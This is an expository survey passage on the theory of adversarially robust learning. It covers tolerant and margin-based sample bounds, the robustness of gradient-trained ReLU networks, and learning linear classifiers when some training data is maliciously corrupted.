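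Bhattacharjee and colleagues state the lower bound for every learning algorithm, but their proof covers only algorithms that output a linear classifier and requires a sample that is large relative to the dimension.

Researchers had already found gaps between robust and ordinary learning on data whose classes overlap. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) and Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) studied two Gaussian classes. No classifier is perfect on such data, and the gap depends on how much the best possible robust error exceeds the best possible ordinary error. If these are 10% and 1%, for example, the learner's excess robust error is about ten times its excess ordinary error. On the line segments, both optimal errors are zero, so the gap must come from the difficulty of locating the robust classifier.

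### Learning with an excess margin

When the margin is wider than the attacker's reach, the learner can use any of a range of hyperplanes instead of having to find one exact hyperplane. If the attacker can move each data point a Euclidean distance of up to r, and the data have margin r + γ, then the balls of points the attacker can reach have margin γ. A linear classifier that labels every point in these balls correctly is robust on the original data, so robust learning becomes ordinary learning with a smaller margin.

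The algorithm of Bhattacharjee and colleagues is a perceptron with adversarial training. For each example (x, y), it computes the attacker's best move against the current weight vector w. In the Euclidean case this moves x straight towards the boundary and, if necessary, across it:

z = x − y·r·w/‖w‖.

If w misclassifies z, the algorithm adds yz to w. Otherwise w is robust on this example and stays the same. Every z belongs to the enlarged data, so the perceptron's mistake bound applies. If the enlarged data lie within distance R of the origin and the separating hyperplane passes through the origin, the algorithm makes at most (R/γ)² updates. Stopping after a random number of examples gives an expected robust error of at most (R/γ)²/(m + 1).

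For data in a ball of radius 1 and an attacker with r = 0.1, R is 1.1. The table compares how many examples guarantee an expected error of 1% in each setting.

| Margin | Excess margin γ | Examples for 1% ordinary error | Examples for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2,500 | 12,100 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 4,400 | 48,400 |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 8,300 | 1.21 million |
| 0.101 | 0.001 | 9,800 | 121 million |

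Halving the margin from 0.2 to about 0.1 quadruples the requirement for ordinary learning, but the requirement for robust learning grows without limit as the margin approaches r. Ignoring constants, the general bound of order n/ε becomes the better one when γ falls below R/√n. An excess margin therefore helps only if it is above about 0.035 with 1,000 coordinates, or about 0.0011 with a million.

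For attacks in other norms, the absence of n from the bound can be misleading, because R and γ are still Euclidean. An attacker who can change each of 10,000 coordinates by 0.001 can move an input a Euclidean distance of 0.1. This can reduce the margin by 0.1 if the target classifier weights all the coordinates equally, but by only 0.001 if it relies on a single coordinate. In general, an attacker who can change each coordinate by r can reduce the margin by r times the sum of the absolute weights, once w has been scaled to Euclidean length 1.

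Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend the algorithm to kernel classifiers, which are linear after a fixed transformation of the inputs. The data must then have the excess margin in the transformed space, where a small perturbation of the input may move a point far. Finding the attacker's best perturbation also becomes a harder optimization problem, with no general formula.

### Why robustness can be free in the worst case

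The lower bound of n/m is consistent with the 2026 bagging theorems, under which robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. This is because those theorems compare the two tasks on the worst distribution for each, and for linear classifiers ordinary learning also needs on the order of n/ε examples in the worst case.

A margin of r rules out the distributions that make ordinary learning this hard. Ordinary learning then needs only about 1/(r²ε) examples, but robust learning may still need n/ε, which is within the general bound. With r = 0.1 and a million coordinates, robust learning may need about 10,000 times as many examples as ordinary learning.

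Most of the additional examples do not need labels. On the line segments, the learner can easily infer a point's label once it has a roughly correct boundary, and unlabelled points show where the gaps end as well as labelled ones do. This agrees with the semi-supervised result of Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, in which only the number of unlabelled examples grows with n.

### Competing with a more cautious benchmark

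For classes other than linear classifiers, the counterpart of an excess margin is tolerance. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, compare the learner's robust error at radius r with the best that any hypothesis in the class achieves at a larger radius, (1 + α)r. The learner succeeds if

robust error of the output at radius r ≤ lowest robust error in the class at radius (1 + α)r + ε.

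One argument for a wider margin is that the exact radius is usually somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows precisely how large a perturbation must be to change the true label. A learner that protects against r = 0.1 and competes with the best hypothesis at 0.11 may therefore be good enough. If some hypothesis has zero robust error at the larger radius, the data are tolerantly realizable. For linear classifiers with r = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this means an excess margin of 0.01 beyond r.

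Their simplest learner follows a common practical recipe called perturb-and-smooth. It randomly perturbs each training input, trains an ordinary learner on the result, and obtains a hypothesis h. To classify a new input, it takes the majority label that h gives to points nearby. For tolerantly realizable data with n coordinates and a class of VC dimension d, the number of examples is at most of order

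d·(1 + 1/α)^(O(n))/ε.

The exponential dependence on n arises because random perturbations rarely land in any particular small region. A hypothesis can be correct on almost all random perturbations of x and still be wrong throughout a small ball that the attacker can reach. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1r fills only about one part in 26 billion of a ball of radius 1.1r. The ordinary learner's error on perturbed inputs must therefore be extremely small to rule out mistakes of that size. Without tolerance, perturb-and-smooth can fail altogether.

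Ashtiani and colleagues avoid the exponential factor with a more complicated learner based on sample compression. It works in the agnostic setting and uses on the order of dn·log(1 + 1/α)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) obtains a related bound from an online learning algorithm. This bound replaces n·log(1 + 1/α) with roughly the logarithm of the number of balls of radius αr needed to cover the input space, so it also applies to metric spaces without a well-behaved dimension.

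### One run of RERM at a random radius

Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) is a proper learner and is simpler than sample compression. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that RERM works if the learner first enlarges the perturbation sets by a random amount. The paper allows sets of any shape in n-dimensional space, so it expresses tolerance as a distance s instead of a ratio. The learner is compared with the hypothesis that performs best against sets enlarged by s.

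The method requires a regular class, meaning that for some fixed radius, every input lies in a ball of that radius on which the hypothesis gives a single label. Linear classifiers and classifiers with sufficiently smooth boundaries are regular, but a hypothesis that labels everything positive except one isolated point is not.

Regularity allows a finite grid to replace an infinite perturbation set. If an attacker can reach a misclassified point, that point belongs to a small ball of misclassified points. This ball lies within a slightly larger perturbation set, and a fine enough grid has a point in the ball. RERM against finite sets of k points increases the sample size by only a factor of log k. The number of grid points is exponential in n, so its logarithm is proportional to n. The resulting sample size is of order dn/ε², multiplied by a logarithm that involves n, the diameter of the sets,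 s, ε and δ.

Choosing the enlargement at random makes it unlikely that the small difference between the two sets changes the benchmark by much. For ε = δ = 0.1, the learner draws the enlargement uniformly between s/700 and s. As the enlargement grows, the lowest robust error on the sample can only rise, and by at most 1 in total, so it can rise sharply in only a few places. The probability that it rises by more than 1/30 over the last s/700 before the chosen enlargement is at most about 4%.

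Without tolerance, proper learners can fail even for linear classifiers. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues consider linear classifiers whose boundaries pass within a fixed distance W of the origin, and divide a sphere of radius slightly above W into many patches. Every such boundary cuts the sphere, so no classifier labels the whole sphere negative, but for any patch, some classifier is positive only inside it. The researchers build perturbation sets from unions of these patches, adapting the 2019 construction of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, which defeats every proper learner.

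For every sample size, a proper learner then has robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some robustly realizable distribution. This does not happen when the perturbation sets are balls of a fixed radius. In that case, RERM learns linear classifiers from about n/ε² examples. With arbitrary sets, a fixed tolerance s limits how finely the sets can distinguish between boundaries.

The learner also needs enough access to the perturbation sets. If it can only draw random points from them, in some cases it needs at least on the order of (D/s)ⁿ draws, where D is the diameter of the sets. RERM assumes the learner can minimize error over an entire set.

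### Smoothing a robust hypothesis

Not all classes are regular, and Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, prove that some cannot be learned properly even with tolerance. Their examples have VC dimension 1 and use Euclidean balls as perturbation sets. Ashtiani et al. therefore use an "almost proper" learner, which runs RERM once at radius (1 + α)r to obtain h, then labels each test input z with the majority label of h in the ball of radius αr around z.

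Suppose the smoothed predictor is wrong at a point z within r of a data point x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. That ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + α)r around x and fills a share (α/(1 + α))ⁿ of it. By a standard result of VC theory, some finite set of points in the larger ball includes a point from every mistake region of this size, for every hypothesis in the class. RERM generalizes in the usual way against an attacker limited to this finite set.

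The set has on the order of d·(1 + 1/α)ⁿ points, but again only its logarithm affects the sample size. In the tolerantly realizable case, the learner needs about

d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/α))/ε

examples, up to further logarithmic factors. With n = 10 and α = 0.1, the tiny volume that contributes a factor of 26 billion to the analysis of perturb-and-smooth contributes a factor of about 24 here. RERM makes the difference because it checks every perturbation of a training example instead of one random perturbation. The finite set appears only in the proof, so the algorithm never has to construct it.

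For agnostic learning, the 2025 paper replaces the smoothing step with a grid. The learner runs RERM against the grid points in each larger ball and gives every new input the label that h assigns to the nearest grid point. The sample size grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. In both versions, the final predictor may lie outside the class, but its boundary stays close to that of a hypothesis in the class.

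### What tolerance still offers after 2026

Apart from the confidence terms, the 2026 bounds are of order d/ε for robustly realizable data and d/ε² for agnostic learning, which improves on all these general tolerant bounds. The 2026 bounds contain neither n nor α, and they give a stronger guarantee because the learner competes with the best hypothesis at the attacker's actual radius. Montasser makes this comparison explicitly for the 2025 bound in the realizable case. The factor removed, n·log(1 + 1/α), is about 2,400 when n = 1,000 and α = 0.1.

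| Learner | Output | Training | Examples, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-and-smooth, 2022 | smoothed hypothesis | one ordinary learner | d·(1 + 1/α)^(O(n))/ε |
| RERM at a random radius, 2022 | hypothesis in the class | one run of RERM | dn/ε² |
| RERM and smoothing, 2025 | smoothed hypothesis | one run of RERM | dn·log(1 + 1/α)/ε |
| Bagging without tolerance, 2026 | majority vote | order d* runs of RERM | d/ε |

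Tolerance can still reduce the amount of training. Montasser's lower bound shows that some problems require d* runs of RERM without tolerance, where d* is the dual VC dimension, while the 2025 tolerant learner always uses one. The comparison is not exact, because the lower bound relies on specially constructed perturbation sets and the tolerant learner assumes balls or similar sets. Smoothing also moves some of the computation to prediction, since the predictor must evaluate h at many nearby points to estimate the majority.

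Another reason to use tolerance is the form of the learner's output. A regular class allows a proper learner, which outputs a single hypothesis from the class, for perturbation sets of any shape, while bagging normally produces a vote over many hypotheses. For linear classifiers, an excess margin can also reduce the sample size below what the general bounds give. For Euclidean attacks, the perceptron needs on the order of 1/((αr)²ε) examples regardless of n, whereas the 2026 bounds give n/ε.

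### When a few labels are wrong

If some linear classifier is robust on the whole sample, standard optimization methods can find one efficiently. For an attack with norm at most r, w is robust on an example if y⟨w, x⟩ exceeds r times the dual norm of w, which is the Euclidean length for a Euclidean attack. The search is efficient because the weight vectors that satisfy this condition on every example form a convex set.

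Random label errors need not make the task intractable. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) gives an efficient robust learner for linear classifiers (halfspaces) when each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability. The learner works for attacks in any ℓp norm.

The task becomes much harder when the exceptions can follow any pattern. In *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) study data in the unit ball and hyperplanes through the origin. Let OPT be the smallest share of the data that any such classifier mislabels or leaves within r of its boundary, which is the lowest possible robust error against Euclidean attacks of radius r. The learner must output a linear classifier with error at most K·OPT + ε, for some factor K ≥ 1. On the order of 1/(r²ε²) examples are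 enough to achieve K = 1, so the difficulty is computational.

| Factor K | Output | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | linear classifier | poly(n)·(1/ε)^(Õ(1/r²)) |
| 1.01 | linear classifier | poly(n/ε)·2^(Õ(1/r²)) |
| any K ≥ 1 | linear classifier | poly(n)·(1/ε)^(Õ(1/(Kr)²)) |
| any K ≥ 1 | any predictor | poly(n/ε)·2^(Õ(1/(Kr))) |

Here poly means polynomial, and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The first and last rows are earlier results, and the middle two are by Diakonikolas and colleagues. For r = 0.1, ignoring constants and the hidden factors, the exponential term is 2¹⁰⁰ for a proper learner with K = 1.01 and 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, for an improper learner with a similar K. The improper learners in the last row also need a number of examples that grows exponentially with 1/(Kr), and their guarantee covers only ordinary error.

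The algorithm for K = 1.01 uses the margin to narrow its search. The best weight vector w* has |⟨w*, x⟩| ≥ r on most of the data, so the average of ⟨w*, x⟩² is at least about r². In the unit ball, the average squared projections onto a full set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 2/r² of the directions, or 200 for r = 0.1, can have an average of r²/2 or more. Because the algorithm picks the directions by their share of the data's variation, part of w* must lie in the space that these high-average directions span. The algorithm tries a fine grid of candidates in that space, repeats the procedure on the points that each candidate misclassifies, and outputs the best classifier it finds. The number of candidates is exponential in the number of directions, which produces the term 2^(Õ(1/r²)).

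These results are relevant to robust learning because the proper learners of Diakonikolas and colleagues also guarantee low robust error at radius 0.99r, compared with the optimum at r. This is tolerant learning with α of about 0.01. Any constant below 1 can replace 0.99, though the running time increases. A 2020 sequel by the same researchers, *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, covers other norms and shows that proper learning is computationally harder under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓp attacks for any finite p ≥ 2.

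The exponential running time is probably unavoidable for proper learners. Diakonikolas and colleagues convert logical formulas with k variables into learning problems with a margin of about 1/√k. If a formula is satisfiable, some classifier does well with that margin, and if it is far from satisfiable, every linear classifier has a high error. A proper learner with a constant K and a running time of 2^((1/r)^1.99) could distinguish these cases in about 2^(k^0.995) steps, which would contradict the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that such problems take time exponential in k.

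More tolerance does not remove this obstacle, because the hardness result already applies to a learner that only needs low ordinary error compared with the best robust error at radius r. Learning in polynomial time is possible if K is large enough. The perceptron achieves K of about 1/r, so for r = 0.1 its error can be up to about 10% when the best robust error is 1%. Under stronger complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time proper learner can reduce K below some fixed power of 1/r.

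## Do neural networks trained on separated data become robust?

Ordinary training can produce a fragile network even when the classes are far apart and a robust network of the same size exists. Researchers have proved this for some two-layer networks. Gradient descent, the standard training method, enlarges a margin that depends on the size of the network's weights, but this margin can grow while the decision boundary stays close to the data.

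Trained networks also fall well short of what separation permits on real images. In CIFAR-10, the smallest gap between classes is more than three times what robustness to the usual attack requires. Yet *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports only about 74% accuracy under that attack, a record at the time, compared with about 94% on unaltered images. Some of the shortfall arises because the attack can change an image so much that people no longer see the original class. The paper estimates that people classify about 90% of attacked images correctly.

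That network had adversarial training. The theorems below mostly concern ordinary training, which uses only unperturbed examples.

### The margin that gradient descent enlarges

A network with weights θ computes a number Φ(θ; x) from an input x, and the sign of that number is the predicted label. Gradient descent changes θ in small steps that reduce a loss, such as the sum of exp(−yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ)) over the training examples. Once the network predicts every training label correctly, moving its outputs farther from zero still reduces this loss, so the weights keep growing.

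In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L, so the predicted labels stay the same. Two-layer ReLU networks are homogeneous with L = 2. Each hidden neuron computes max(0, ⟨w, x⟩ + b), and the network outputs a weighted sum of the results. To compare networks whose weights differ in size, one can use the normalized margin, which is the smallest value of yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) on the training set divided by ‖θ‖^L.

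Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove that once the loss is low enough for every training label to be correct, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The direction of θ tends towards stationary points of the problem

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

A stationary point satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal. For ReLU networks, the theorem applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps.

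Because the loss is exponential, training concentrates more and more on the examples with the smallest outputs as the weights grow. If two examples have outputs of 10 and 12 in the correct direction, the first contributes about 7 times as much to the loss as the second. Once the weights have grown enough to double both outputs, the first contributes about 55 times as much.

For a linear classifier through the origin, the normalized margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, and maximizing it gives the support vector machine. For a general network, dividing the normalized margin by a constant that limits how fast the output can change with the input gives only a lower bound on that distance. Lyu and Li suggested on this basis that longer training might improve robustness, and they saw noticeable improvements in their experiments.

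### A larger margin with a closer boundary

The normalized margin and the distance to the boundary can also move in opposite directions. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example for any even dimension. With 10,000 coordinates, there are 10,000 training points, and point i is 100 in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first half are labeled positive and the second half negative. Any two points are about 141 apart, so separation alone allows robustness to perturbations of length up to about 70.

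Two networks classify these points correctly. Each has one hidden unit per coordinate, with a second-layer weight of +1 for positive points and −1 for negative ones. They differ in whether the hidden units have a threshold.

| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Output of hidden unit i | max(0, xᵢ/50 − 1) | max(0, xᵢ/100) |
| Network output on training points | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
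| Squared length of all weights | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Normalized margin | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Perturbation that flips a label | at least 50 | 2.83 is enough |

An attacker can perturb a positive point in the second network by adding 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative points. Each of the corresponding units then outputs 0.0004, and together they subtract 2 from the network's output, which falls from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.83.

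In the first network, those units stay at zero until a coordinate reaches 50. The thresholds make the network robust, but they lengthen the weight vector without raising the outputs on the training points. The fragile network's normalized margin is about twice as large.

### One perturbation for every training point

Vardi and colleagues prove that, for certain datasets, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions is fragile in this way. In these datasets, the m training points have length √n, where n is the number of coordinates, and are nearly perpendicular. The theorem requires m ≤ (n + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two of the points. Each class must also contain at least a fraction c of the points.

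An attacker can then flip the network's prediction on every training point with a single vector z, of length at most of order √(n/(c²m)), by subtracting it from positive points and adding it to negative ones. With 3,000 perpendicular points in 10,000 dimensions, half in each class, this bound is about 3.7, ignoring the constant. On the same data, a network with one thresholded unit per point withstands perturbations of length nearly 50. The theorem holds for networks of any width, so adding units does not prevent the attack.

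The vector z is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the positive points minus the sum of the negative ones. Under the KKT conditions, the weight vector of each hidden unit is a combination of the training points that activate it. Units with positive second-layer weights add positive points and subtract negative ones, and units with negative second-layer weights do the reverse. The proof for a positive point x has three steps:

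1. The network's output on every training point is exactly +1 or −1, so the attacker only has to change it by 2.
2. Subtracting z from x does not raise the input to any positive unit, because the points are nearly perpendicular and the terms with matching signs dominate.
3. Subtracting z raises the input to every negative unit. Some of these units may be inactive at x, but their inputs are only slightly below zero. A small part of the perturbation activates them, and the rest lowers the network's output by at least 2.

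The perturbation can be short because it combines small moves along m nearly perpendicular directions. Their total effect on the output grows in proportion to m, but the length of the combined move grows only in proportion to √m.

The theorem only covers training sets smaller than the input dimension, but Vardi and colleagues found the same behaviour in larger ones. They trained networks on up to n^1.5 random points, where n is the input dimension and ranged from 100 to 1,000. One short perturbation flipped the classification of every point whose output was within 10% of the smallest. These points made up at least 92% of the sample. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

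### Clusters and new data

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that overfitting does not explain why networks are fragile on their training points when the data is clustered. The data distribution has k equally likely clusters, each with a single label and Gaussian noise around a centre of length √n. The centres are nearly perpendicular, and k must be small compared with n. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate and the centres are random, k can be of order √n, up to logarithmic factors.

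With about k ln²(n) training examples, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions has a small error on new data. But a perturbation of order √(n/(c²k)) changes the label these networks predict for almost every test point, where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one thresholded unit per cluster is also accurate, and it withstands perturbations of √n/8 on almost every test point. The size of the attack is given only up to a constant, so the bounds show that this network is more robust only when there are many clusters.

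If the clusters are tight, with noise of standard deviation 1/√n per coordinate, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same examples withstands perturbations of order √n. The data are therefore sufficient to learn a robust classifier in this case, and a simple algorithm finds one quickly, so the failure is specific to training a ReLU network by gradient flow.

Frei and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier. A linear classifier must use all k centres at once to separate the clusters, so an attacker can exploit all k directions. If we rescale perpendicular centres to length 1, the largest margin a linear classifier through the origin can achieve is 1/√k, or 0.1 for 100 clusters, whereas the distance between any two centres is about 1.41. Although the trained ReLU network is nonlinear, it is sensitive to the same combination of directions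 and gains little from the larger distance between centres.

The attack direction depends only on the centres and their labels, so it works on almost all inputs and on every network that satisfies the KKT conditions. Experimenters had already observed both effects, known as universal and transferable perturbations.

### Learning averages instead of clusters

The KKT theorems describe the limit of infinite training time. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient descent after finitely many steps and finds the same weakness. When the cluster centres are perpendicular, each positive hidden unit learns approximately the sum of all the positive centres, and each negative unit the sum of the negative ones. The network classifies clean data almost perfectly, but its accuracy is close to zero against perturbations of order √(n/k).

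The proof requires a small random initialization, a fixed second layer and at least on the order of k¹⁰ coordinates, which is about ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. But in experiments, the averaging appeared with ten clusters and only 3,072 coordinates.

Training on more detailed labels can make a network robust. Li and colleagues prove that if the network learns to predict the cluster instead of the class, each hidden unit aligns with a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities for the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √n. A fragile network can also fit the detailed labels almost perfectly, but gradient descent finds the robust one.

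The effect also appeared on images. Li and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one network on the group labels and another on the original ten. Under attack, the network trained on the ten classes predicted the group more accurately. The same was true for odd and even digits in MNIST.

### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two-class labels and change the hidden units. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, computes

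max(0, ⟨w, x⟩)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)-th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. With p = 3, this factor halves the output of a unit on two perpendicular centres if the unit points midway between them, but doesn't change its output on a centre it points at directly.

The change affects what the units learn early in training, while the network's weights are still small. Each positive unit turns towards a weighted sum of the positive centres that activate it and away from the negative centres that activate it. Each centre's coefficient is proportional to the (p − 1)-th power of its cosine with the unit.

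Suppose only two centres activate a unit, both are positive, and their cosines with the unit are 0.8 and 0.6. With p = 1, the two centres have equal weight, so the unit turns towards their average. With p = 2, the weighted sum points in the unit's direction, so the unit does not turn. With p = 3, the weights are in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36, and the unit turns towards the nearer centre.

For k perpendicular centres of length 1 and little noise, Min and Vidal compare the two classifiers that these dynamics should produce. The classifier built from averages fails against perturbations slightly larger than 1/√k, while the one built from individual centres, with p of at least 2, withstands perturbations up to nearly √2/2 (about 0.71). With 100 clusters, the second threshold is about seven times the first. In 2024 they could only conjecture that training reaches these classifiers, but experiments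 with ten clusters supported the conjecture.

Min and Vidal (2025) proved the robust half of the conjecture a year later. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* shows that gradient flow on a pReLU network with p > 2 finds a nearly optimal robust classifier without training on adversarial examples. No classifier can do much better, because at a perturbation radius of √2/2 every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% if each class has half of the clusters.

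The theorem assumes tight clusters, equal numbers of examples from each, small initial weights and a squared loss. The margin theorem of Lyu and Li does not apply to this loss. The robustness comes from the directions that the units take early in training and does not depend on margin maximization at the end.

On data with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a pReLU network with p = 3 had nearly optimal robustness, while a deeper ReLU network and a tanh network remained fragile. Networks that classified MNIST digits as odd or even also became more robust as p increased, even though the cluster assumptions do not hold on MNIST and the networks' units did not learn individual digits.

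Another approach is to build the classifier directly from the clusters. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this with the approximate clusters that images form in the internal representations of pretrained networks.

### Slow progress towards the best boundary

Even when gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, it may take too long to get close. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for a network with two ReLU units trained on two points, at −1 and +1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, which gives a margin of 1. Gradient descent reaches it in the limit, but for almost every starting point, the gap between its margin and 1 after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

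The boundary lies at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂), where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weight and threshold of unit i. During training, the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like ln t. If the thresholds start at zero, as is common, the boundary starts at 0. Training first moves the boundary away from 0 and then very slowly back.

In about 10% of successful runs from a standard random initialization, the numerator settles at 1 or more. With a numerator of 1, the boundary is within 0.1 of the optimum once the denominator reaches 10, which takes on the order of 100,000 steps at the experiments' step size of 0.05. Getting within 0.01 requires a denominator of 100 and more than 10⁴⁰ steps, so training in this example can reach a moderately good margin in a practical number of steps, but not a nearly optimal one.

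For linear classifiers, adversarial training changes which margin gradient descent maximizes. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies attacks that can change each coordinate by only a limited amount. Under these attacks, the weights tend towards the direction with the largest excess margin. A 2020 proof required step sizes exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. The new analysis allows larger steps and establishes faster convergence.

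## How much corrupted training data can a margin alone absorb?

A malicious adversary replaces a random fraction, about η, of the training examples with labelled points of its choice. The margin assumption covers only the clean examples, so the replacements may lie on the boundary or far from it. A margin usually does not lower the error that the adversary can force on a learner with unlimited time, but it greatly helps a polynomial-time learner, which can then tolerate a noise rate proportional to the margin, regardless of the input dimension.

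### A limit that a margin does not move

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) showed that for almost any class, no learner can guarantee error ε once the corruption rate η exceeds ε/(1 + ε), even with unlimited data. For ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

An example with two points and two linear classifiers proves this, even with a large margin. The data are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target's weight vector is either (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2. Both targets label (1, 0) positive, but the first labels (0, 1) positive and the second negative. Each point is 1/√2, or about 0.71, from both boundaries.

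Suppose (0, 1) has probability 0.1 and the noise rate is 1/11. Whenever the adversary gets to replace an example, it inserts (0, 1) with the wrong label. Of 1,100 examples, it replaces about 100, and about 100 of the 1,000 clean ones are (0, 1) with the right label. The learner therefore sees (0, 1) equally often with each label under either target, and a larger sample doesn't change this. Any classifier must pick one label for (0, 1), so its error is 10% for one of the two targets. In general, at noise rate η, the labels balance when (0, 1) has probability η/(1 − η), which is the error the adversary can force. This error exceeds 10% when η is above 1/11.

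For classifiers through the origin, the argument fails once the margin γ exceeds 1/√2. The vectors yᵢxᵢ and yx then make an angle of less than 90° for any two clean examples, so yᵢ⟨xᵢ, x⟩ always has the sign of the correct label of x. A majority vote of these signs over the training set is therefore right on every test point if more than half of the examples are clean. The argument still works at larger margins if the boundary need not pass through the origin. On a line, the points −1 and 1 are both at least 1 away from a boundary at 0 and from a boundary at −2, and these two boundaries can agree on the label of 1 but disagree on the label of −1.

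A learner with unlimited time can nearly reach the limit by choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest examples. The target disagrees with at most about a share η of the sample, so the chosen hypothesis does too. Even if all its mistakes fall on the clean examples, which make up a share 1 − η, its error on them is at most η/(1 − η). But learning with a noise rate close to the limit takes a lot of data. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that at a noise rate Δ below the limit, learning a class of VC dimension d requires at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. For ε = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, that is 100,000 + 1,000d, ignoring constants.

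### Halving the error with a coin

The Kearns–Li limit applies to learners that output a fixed label for each input. In the example, a learner that instead tosses a coin each time it labels (0, 1) has an expected error of 5% under either target. No learner can guarantee a lower expected error, because the sample contains no information about which target is correct.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that, at noise rate η, randomized prediction cannot guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)). They could approach this bound only with samples larger than the whole input domain. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they reached 6/7 of the deterministic error. The learner in Blanc's *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) comes within τ of the bound using on the order of d/τ² examples. For a target error of 10%, randomization raises the highest tolerable noise rate from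 9.1% to 16.7%.

Blanc's learner looks for a randomized predictor whose expected number of mistakes on the examples that agree with c is at most half the number of examples that disagree with c, for every hypothesis c in the class. If c is the target, only corrupted examples can disagree with it, so the expected number of mistakes on clean examples is at most half the number of corrupted examples. This gives the error bound. In the two-point sample, either target agrees with 100 copies of (0, 1) and disagrees with the other 100. A coin toss makes 50 expected mistakes on the copies that agree, which is half the number that disagree.

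To find the predictor, the learner keeps a weighted collection of hypotheses. The predictor chooses either label with equal probability where the weight is evenly split, and answers "positive" with probability at least 3/4 where two thirds of the weight is on the positive label. In each round, the learner finds the hypothesis that violates the condition most and shifts weight towards it. A constant multiple of 1/τ rounds is enough. Finding that hypothesis means fitting the examples as well as possible, with extra weight on those the current predictor gets wrong. This fitting problem is NP-hard in the worst case for linear classifiers, so Blanc's theorem establishes the achievable error but doesn't give an efficient algorithm for them.

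Random choices matter only for inputs that have substantial probability, like (0, 1). If no single input does, the learner can toss the coin once for each input and keep the results, which gives a deterministic classifier with nearly the same error. The lower bound of η/(2(1 − η)), however, does not require isolated points. In *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, Li (2026) proves it for data that form smooth clusters and keep a margin, using two targets that disagree on one of the clusters.

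### What the margin does for efficient learners

Without assumptions about the data, the usual benchmark for efficient learning of linear classifiers on n coordinates is a noise rate of order ε/n, a benchmark that dates to Kearns and Li. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.1, that rate is about one corrupted example in 100,000.

A margin lets a learner tolerate some corrupted data even with no change to the algorithm. About 1/(γ²ε) clean examples are enough to learn a linear classifier with margin γ to error ε, so if the corruption rate η is well below εγ², the sample probably contains no corrupted examples. The perceptron does better, tolerating a rate of order εγ. Each mistake on a clean example increases ⟨w, w*⟩ by at least γ, where w is the perceptron's weight vector and w* is the target's. A corrupted example can lower this inner product by as much as 1, which undoes the progress from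 1/γ clean mistakes. K corrupted examples therefore add on the order of K/γ mistakes to the usual 1/γ². As long as η is well below εγ, the added mistakes fall on much less than a fraction ε of the examples.

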